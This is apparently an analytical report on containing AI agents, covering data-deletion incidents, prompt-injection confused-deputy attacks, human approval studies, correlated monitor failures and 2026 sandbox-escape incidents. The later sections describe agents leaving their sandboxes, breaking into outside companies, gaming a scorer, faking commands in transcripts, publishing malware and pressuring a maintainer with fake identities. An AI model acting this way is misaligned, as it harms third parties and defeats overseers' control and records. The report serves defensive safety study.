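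The command deleted 2.5 years of data, along with the automatic backups, which Amazon's cloud service removes when a customer deletes the database. Amazon had kept a hidden copy and took 24 hours to make it available. Grigorev then recovered everything. He has since turned on deletion protection and exports a copy every night to storage that Terraform does not manage. If he had been making those nightly copies before the deletion, he could have lost at most about a day's data.

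In the third case, the owner did not get everything back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to the production server of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a sports competition show. News came out in October 2026 that the agent had deleted the finished season. The backup system had failed too, so the editors had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage, which survived. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Either way, a tested backup on another system would have limited the loss to the work done since the last copy.

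Grigorev recovered his data from a copy he didn't know about, so he could not have relied on it in a containment argument made in advance. The TV producers expected to have a backup but had none. A company can rely on a backup to claim a ceiling on harm only if it has restored from that backup in a test.

### When someone else gives the instructions

A prompt injection attack can also make an agent misuse its access. Security engineers call a program manipulated this way a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

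*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the file contains what the user said not to send.

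Partitioning cannot prevent this, because the supplier's note comes in and the file goes out through permitted channels, just as they would if the user had asked for the raw rows. Designs such as CaMeL, which keep untrusted text out of the agent's planning, block many of these attacks, but the consequence premise has to cover the attacks that get through. The cautious way to estimate L is to assume that an attacker controls the agent completely and can send anything the agent can read to anyone the agent can contact. The company can reduce that loss by giving the agent that reads suppliers' notes access to the totals but not to the raw rows.

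Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that requires approval for outgoing actions once an agent has read any data, unless the recipient is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs in which attacks had succeeded, and could identify the harmful action in 29 of them. The guard would have paused that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that requires approval before any change would have paused it in 18. But the guard would have let the invoice file through, because the auditor was on the approved list.

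Hossain and colleagues instead built a monitor that records which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of attacks in which one agent carried out the harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little effect on legitimate tasks. This is strong protection, but the results support only a statistical claim.

Ordinary mistakes may be a more common problem than attacks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Hidden instructions contributed to 21 of them, while in 130 the model simply did the wrong thing. The share of attacks could be higher than these reports suggest, since victims often don't notice a quiet theft.

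### Backups and undo

Zhong and colleagues could tell from some of the reports whether the user recovered what was lost. In 40% of those, some or all of the loss was permanent. Recovery was easy in 31% and took considerable effort in 29%. The 40% figure probably overstates how often losses are permanent, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute.

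The same researchers built a file system called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, and they interrupted the user less often with it. This is unusually good protection for so little disruption to routine work, but it covers only files.

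Agents are much worse at recovering without this kind of help. *UndoBench* (2026) tested cases where an agent makes a change but the confirmation is lost, so retrying might, for example, pay a bill twice. Two models recovered in only about 21% of cases, though with wide margins of error. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that even the strongest screen-operating agents it tested had limited ability to return to an earlier state. Newer models may do better, but a containment argument should rely on the stored copy rather than the agent's skill at repairing damage.

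Restoring a copy can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring an old version of a file erased any edits a colleague had made since. Merging the versions preserved those edits when they were in a different paragraph. Where the edits overlapped, the program left the decision to a person.

### Delays and narrower access

A delay before deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but it did not help PocketOS. The company's hosting provider, Railway, held deletions for 48 hours if customers made them through its website, but immediately carried out those sent by other programs. Railway says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it restored the data and now applies the delay to both. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

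Delays suit deletions because people usually notice when data is deleted. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm at once and another 10% noticed later. The 8% who never noticed were mostly victims of stolen passwords or keys, and delaying deletions doesn't help them. The cost is modest and comes mainly from storing data that customers did want to delete.

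Narrower access would have helped PocketOS too. The agent had found a token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole Railway account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. The incident was partly a failure of the boundary, since nobody had given the agent that token for its task.

Narrow access is less convenient. Grigorev says that separate cloud accounts for testing and live systems would have made his accident technically impossible, but he decided against them because he works alone and didn't want the extra administration.

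### Human approval

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four designs:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
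| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but it doubled the time per decision. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Even with the best design, a reviewer who judged ten harmful requests independently would approve at least one of them 94% of the time. Reviewers at work may do worse, because they might see one harmful request in a thousand and stop expecting any.

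Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. People who set standing rules answered about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 39.6%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Some of the unwanted actions were minor, such as phoning the airport, but about a third of the people who reviewed every action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

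People may also turn the prompts off. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. If snapshots cover changes to files and a spending cap covers small purchases, reviewers get fewer prompts and have more time to check an attachment's contents before the agent sends it.

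## How much protection do several different monitors add?

A company that doubts its monitor can add another. The monitors' miss rates can be multiplied, as for the office-supplies agent's two safeguards, only if their misses are independent. In that case, if each monitor misses 1% of an agent's harmful actions, two monitors would both miss only 1 action in 10,000, and three would all miss only one in a million.

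The monitors' miss rates can be multiplied together only if the monitors fail independently, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely. Designers hope to achieve this with diverse monitors, built in different ways so that they won't miss the same things. Software engineers tested a similar idea in the 1980s by having many people write the same program separately.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

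In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the programs run at once, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already been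 through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in under 1% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. The actual number was 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the arithmetic has limited precision. At least two checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Shared teaching doesn't explain this, because each of the common faults the researchers first analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

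Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was a class project with weak testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that none of the critics' own experiments had tested for independence. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had also found that failures were not independent.

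The reply is convincing on this narrow point. It is less clear how far the result extends to professional programmers or large systems, since students wrote all the programs and the longest had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

Voting still helped a lot. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, a single program failed in about 700 cases per million on average, and a group of three voting together failed in about 40. If the programs had failed at the same rates but independently, the group would have failed in about one. Voting therefore reduced failures about 17-fold, rather than the more than 600-fold expected under independence.

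### Why separate monitors miss the same cases

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained mathematically that programs written independently can still fail together because some cases are harder than others for everyone. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the idea in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). If one program fails on a randomly chosen case, that case is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

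The same reasoning applies to monitors. Let θ be the difficulty of a case, meaning the chance that a monitor built in a given way will miss it. Let p be the average of θ over all cases, which is the monitor's miss rate. On any one case, two separately built monitors both miss with probability θ². Averaging this over all cases gives:

P(both miss) = p² + variance of θ

The simple multiplication gives p², which is right only if every case is equally hard.

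Suppose 1% of harmful actions are hard, and a monitor misses half of them. It misses about 0.5% of the rest, so its overall miss rate is 1%. Two such monitors both miss a quarter of the hard cases, which is 0.25% of all cases. They almost never both miss an easy one. Three monitors all miss an eighth of the hard cases:

| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with shared hard cases |
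| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.125% |
| 7 | 0.000000000001% | 0.008% |

Two monitors miss 25 times as many cases as they would if their misses were independent. For three monitors, the ratio is 1,250. It takes seven monitors to do slightly better than two independent ones.

Tests can easily fail to detect that two monitors miss some of the same cases. If both monitors miss the same 0.25% of cases, a 300-case test has a 47% chance of including none of them. Multiplying the monitors' separate miss rates requires far less testing than measuring the joint rate directly, but it assumes that the misses are independent, which such a short test cannot establish.

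Designers can do better by making the monitors find different things hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs built by different methods, A and B:

P(both miss) = p(A) × p(B) + covariance of θ(A) and θ(B)

The covariance is negative if the cases that are hard for one monitor tend to be easy for the other. Suppose one monitor reads an agent's code and another watches its network traffic, and each has its own 1% of hard cases, with no overlap. Only about 0.008% of cases get past both monitors, slightly fewer than if their misses were independent. It is difficult to know in advance whether two monitors complement each other this well.

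One bound needs no assumption at all. A case that every monitor misses is also a case that the best monitor misses, so:

P(all miss) ≤ miss rate of the best monitor

If the monitors miss 1%, 3% and 5% of cases, together they miss at most 1%. This limit does not depend on the monitors failing independently. But it is no lower than the miss rate of the best monitor alone, even though the other two probably help.

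### How often language models err together

Many proposed monitors for AI agents are language models. Companies train these models on much of the same text, so the same cases are probably hard for different monitors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even between models with different developers and designs.

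These results show how similar the models' mistakes are, but not how often both models are wrong (the joint miss rate). Work on language models used as judges, which grade text or other models' answers, is more useful here. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

The paper also converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges:

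effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

By this formula, nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes. More judges with the same correlation would add little, because the total can never exceed one divided by the correlation, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

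The same correlations can be converted into joint miss rates. If two monitors each miss a fraction p of cases and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a fraction p² + ρp(1 − p). If each misses 1% of cases, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint miss rate of about 0.2%, and a correlation of 0.39 gives 0.4%. The example with shared hard cases has a correlation of 0.24, which is within the range measured for judges. However, the judges erred far more than 1% of the time, and monitors that rarely miss might have a different correlation.

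Some evidence suggests that failures overlap more on unusual cases. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, the programs' failures overlapped more than they would if they were independent, and the overlap was even greater on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

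Voting among three or five programs brought less than half of the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently. Groups that mixed models got about 44% of that improvement and groups from a single model about 25%, while changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less. No pair of models beat the best single model. Most of the models in the study were small or old, so current ones may behave differently.

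*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with more recent models. It gave the original specification to agents from five coding systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometric error, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

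Ron and colleagues consider their result strong evidence for voting, because it cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain seems to come from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting did protect against very bad programs. The worst group of three failed in 419 cases, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

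### One objection or a majority

The value of several monitors also depends on how the company combines their verdicts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote doesn't show which model is right on a given question.

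If any one monitor can block an action without a vote, a harmful action gets through only when all of them miss it. This also causes more false alarms. If each of 15 monitors wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, together they could block up to 15% of them. The company may then need people to review the flagged actions, which brings back the problem of careless approvals.

The monitors' confidence may not help separate good objections from bad ones. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but it suggests that even confident agreement between models from different companies is weak evidence that they are right.

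### A panel of AI reviewers

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a panel of AI reviewers for agents that manage cloud systems. In one example, an agent has to free disk space and deletes a folder called "active", which holds the only backups that could restore the company's database. The agent has permission to delete files there, so ordinary access rules allow the deletion.

In this design, the agent can only propose a change. Depending on the stakes, a panel of two, four or seven reviewers examines the proposal and the evidence for it. The reviewers use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. Their votes carry different weights, and some roles have a veto. A separate program, the gate, makes the change only if it receives enough signed approvals from the right reviewers.

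If the gate works and nobody steals its keys, this design ensures that no change goes through without the required approvals, whatever the agent does. That claim covers the worst case, but the claim that approved changes are safe is statistical, and He and Yu say they cannot guarantee it.

They tested the panel on invented scenarios:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
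| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel using different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of identical models did no better than the agent reviewing itself, which fits the evidence on correlated errors. The diverse panel's result is impressive, but there are several reasons to doubt that the panel would do as well in practice.

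The 0.3% figure comes from only 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on 120 scenarios would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 2.5%. Some of the improvement over identical reviewers may also come from better models rather than diversity, because the identical reviewers all used a small, fast model, while the diverse panel could also draw on two leading ones.

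The reviewers' roles seem to have mattered a lot. When every reviewer had a generic role, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes. Several of the scenarios involved backups, and a reviewer told to look for problems with backups is more likely to find them, but a real accident might fall outside every reviewer's role.

He and Yu also simulated stronger correlation between the reviewers' errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the panel approved 0.8% of unsafe changes, and with complete correlation it approved 8.4%. The correlations measured for language-model judges would therefore weaken the panel only modestly if they also applied here. But nobody can measure how correlated the reviewers' errors are on hazards that no one has thought to test for.

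### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby suggest a different way to combine safeguards that avoids the problem of shared hard cases. One of them encountered the problem in the early 1990s while helping to assess the protection system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it was needed. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

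For a system this simple, assessors can estimate the probability of non-perfection, which is the chance that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. The main result is:

P(both fail when needed) ≤ A's probability of failure on demand × B's probability of non-perfection

The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, it never fails, so both can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
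2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B and does not change from one occasion to the next. A hard case makes A more likely to fail, but it doesn't make B any more likely to contain a fault. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

Step 3 would not work for two probabilities of failure, because a hard case can raise both at once.

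Suppose a panel of AI reviewers misses 1 in 1,000 of an agent's harmful payments, and a simple spending check has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Together they would miss at most 1 in 100,000 harmful payments. The panel's figure would come from testing, and the spending check's mainly from proof and review.

A given check either has a fault or doesn't, so the probability of non-perfection needs careful interpretation. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares developing B to drawing a ball from an urn that contains every program the same development process might have produced. The probability of non-perfection is the chance of drawing a faulty program.

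This matters if many companies use the same check. Suppose 10,000 companies each face one harmful payment a year. The bound gives an average of 0.1 harmful payments missed a year across all of them. But the companies share a single draw from the urn, so there is a 99% chance that the check never fails for any of them and a 1% chance that it has a fault, in which case about ten companies a year could suffer a loss.

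### Doubts that come together

In practice, nobody knows either probability exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements and that B's developers did too.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the requirements are wrong. If they are, A fails on 0.91% of demands and B has a 9.1% chance of being imperfect. Otherwise, the figures are 0.01% and 0.1%. On average, A fails on 0.1% of demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The correct bound is about 8 in 100,000, rather than the 1 in 100,000 you get by multiplying these averages, because wrong requirements raise both figures together.

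Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for everything that could defeat both systems at once, including a shared mistake about the requirements. In that case they assume that the whole system always fails. The bound becomes approximately:

C + A's probability of failure on demand × B's probability of non-perfection

The value used for C, 1 in 100,000, is the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common causes. If A is 1 in 1,000 and B is 1 in 100, their product is also 1 in 100,000, so the total is 2 in 100,000. If A and B each improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C.

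The bound applies each time protection is needed. A reactor that needs it twice a year would have a 0.004% chance of a protection failure in a year. For an agent that attempted 1,000 harmful actions a year, the chance would be about 2%.

Littlewood and Rushby give an example of a common cause from 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but its computers had not moved enough of it to the right tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but a fault stopped it from sending commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both control computers had failed. The designers had used the same mistaken idea of a healthy computer to choose which one was in charge and to decide when to show the warning.

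### Conservative and "quasi-perfect" versions

The value of C is largely a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a method that allows for any link between the two beliefs. The assessor states a claim and a level of confidence for each system, then follows the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's probability of non-perfection is below 1 in 10,000, the rule gives 85% confidence that the whole system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands.

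Most of the average probability of failure comes from the remaining doubt, as it did for the office-supplies agent. If both doubts proved justified together and each system were then certain to fail, that average would be about 5%.

It is also hard to become confident that a program is perfect, because a long run of successful tests might mean either that it has no faults or that it has one that almost never causes a failure. Zhao and colleagues explain that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run of successes would not increase confidence that the program is perfect.

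They therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a probability of failure below some very small number ε. For a reactor that needs protection about 100 times in its lifetime, they suggest an ε of 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99% chance of never failing. If p is A's probability of failure on demand and u is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the new bound is:

P(both fail when needed) ≤ ε(1 − u) + pu

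The extra term covers the small chance that a quasi-perfect B fails. With p at 1 in 1,000, u at 1 in 100 and ε at 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 11 in 100,000, which is 11 times the bound for a possibly perfect B. The two bounds come close only when ε is much smaller. With ε at one in a million, the bound for a quasi-perfect B is 10% higher.

This may suit software agents, because we can test a simple check much faster than a reactor. By the 3/n rule, three million representative tests without a failure would support an ε of one in a million at 95% confidence. A computer could run that many tests of a spending check in a day, if another program could reliably mark the results. The tests would still have to represent the strange payments an agent might attempt.

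### What could a possibly perfect monitor check?

A language model can't plausibly be perfect at judging whether an action is harmful, so a possibly perfect monitor for an agent would have to be a small conventional program that checks a precise rule. Littlewood and Rushby note that engineers can write such a rule in a formal language and have software generate the monitor from it, which avoids mistakes in translating the rule into code.

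The rule itself can still be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as never failing at the critical safety task, so a monitor that correctly applies a bad rule is imperfect. Even for a $10,000 spending cap, the designers have to decide whether a refund frees up money to spend again, which exchange rate to use, and what happens if a supplier adds a delivery charge after the check.

Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitor's rule from the safety case for the whole system, not from the specification of the component being monitored. Critical software usually does what its specification requires, as the Airbus incident shows, so checking it against that specification would catch little. For an agent with a payment card, the monitor should track how much money has left the account. A monitor that only checked whether the agent had filled in the payment form correctly could approve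 every step towards a large loss.

Rules that are narrow enough to prove leave obvious gaps:

| Harm | A rule simple enough for a possibly perfect monitor | Harm the rule would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing a database | Never delete the newest backup that has passed a restore test | Slowly corrupting the data until the backups are corrupt too |
| Exposing a database | Never open its port to every internet address | Opening it to one attacker's address |
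| Giving away control | Never give an account every permission | Giving it the one permission that an attacker needs |
| Taking a website offline | Always keep at least two servers running | Installing faulty software on both |

The multiplication applies only to harm that the rule covers. For other harm, the company has only the AI reviewers. In He and Yu's tests, fixed rules caught about 65% of unsafe changes, which gives a rough idea of how much simple rules might cover.

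Suppose a panel misses 1% of each kind of unsafe change, and a simple monitor covers 65% of unsafe changes with a 1% probability of non-perfection. Together they miss at most about 0.36% of unsafe changes, made up of 0.0065% that the monitor covers and 0.35% that it doesn't. If the panel's misses all fell outside the monitor's rule, the total would be 1%, and an agent that sought out the gaps could push it higher.

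Proving the monitor perfect would lower the total only from 0.36% to 0.35%. Extending its coverage from 65% to 90% would lower the total to 0.11%, even if the monitor still had a 1% chance of being imperfect. The company would therefore gain more from adding a few well-chosen rules than from such a proof, if each rule is simple enough to check.

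## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents that several developers were testing got onto the internet without permission, and some broke into other organisations' computers. Most of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Developers run these tests to find out the most a model can do, so they switch off the filters their products use to block hacking. Preventing harm then depends mostly on containment, so the incidents are a useful test of the four premises.

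### One shared package repository

The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and meant to isolate the containers from each other and from the internet. But all the containers installed software from one shared package repository, which could fetch packages from the internet. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) described this environment as highly isolated, with network access limited to installing packages.

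The repository broke the boundary premise in two ways. It was a covert channel, because agents could leave notes in it for other agents. It was also a way out, because agents found flaws in its software that let them reach the internet through it. OpenAI later published a detailed timeline:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Left a note in the repository asking for a missing file | No response |
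| 26 May | Reached the internet through the repository | One team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the repository | Received an alert, traced it to a test, and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the repository until it went down | Took it offline, fixed the known flaw and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Got back online and set up a new message board | No response |
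| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Received another alert, stopped the tests, and linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

OpenAI had enough warning to act much earlier. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route to other systems, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Stopping a test does very little damage, unlike stopping a half-finished database migration, so OpenAI had a good fallback two weeks before the intrusion and chose not to use it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although a team had seen an agent using it in late May.

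The July repair closed only the routes that OpenAI knew about. Agents were online again within two days of the rebuild. They also made a new message board by writing messages as folder names, which required only the permissions for installing packages. Some of these agents had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and internet access were available, so they may have learned to look for both.

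On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on 20 July, 23 days after the June alert, after finding Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored.

The final response was also slow. An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 entries in the service where OpenAI keeps its secret keys and gained full control of a server.

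### What the agents were after

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had administrator access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours after they first ran code on one server.

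Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they spent days trying to learn how the program worked and how to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for this reason. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

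A designer probably would not have listed an attack on Hugging Face in advance as a way the test might go wrong. The agents had nothing to gain from the attack, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that they were safe.

Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but this did little to limit the harm because hundreds of others carried on. The harm also fell on a company that had no part in the test, so a consequence premise covering only damage to OpenAI would have left it out.

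The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another, though only in small, easily noticed trials. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Still, if a monitor relies on transcripts, the software that writes them is part of the trusted base.

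### A boundary that nobody had checked

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have got online. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

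These agents got online without having to break through anything. Irregular, a company that builds security tests, had supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either of them knowing. Trying to load a web page from inside the environment would probably have revealed the mistake. A mathematically verified kernel would not have helped, because it would have enforced the wrong settings.

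In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took passwords and keys and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

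The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them.

### How the three models reacted

All three models came across signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and kept attacking. Mythos 5 reasoned early that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realised its target was real.

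In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from the newest model's behaviour, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. A later assessment by Anthropic was less favourable. The researchers restarted the models from points partway through the recorded runs, sometimes after changing the evidence in front of them:

- Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
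- Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the evidence that its surroundings were real became clearer. It stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.
- The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic now thinks the models showed recklessness and "biased reasoning", which means reading evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The reruns are a reason not to rely on an agent to stop itself in a containment argument, because one agent's good decision was weak evidence of what the same model would do the next time.

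### One supplier, several developers

Meta had the same problem a few days later. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access. According to a Reuters report in The News, Irregular said that this was the same issue Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve a sandbox escape.

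Google had three incidents in May, also in tests that Irregular ran. In one, the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system, and in the other two it used login details found in a public repository. It stopped each time after working out that the systems belonged to a real company. Willison notes that Google knew about these incidents in July but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

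Three competing developers therefore had similar incidents with a common cause, their shared supplier, even though each might have thought its test programme was separate from the others.

A different tester, Frontier Security, reported in August that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had accessed the internet during a test. According to The Next Web (2026), a misconfiguration had left outbound internet access open, and the model downloaded the test's answers from the code-hosting site GitHub. It did not break into anyone's systems. Callahan reports that Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while the government's UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, blamed the tester's configuration. AISI's explanation is more useful for containment, which has to work whatever a model is inclined to do.

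### Internet access on purpose

AISI had its own incident in July, which involved no hole in the containment boundary. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs.

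In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

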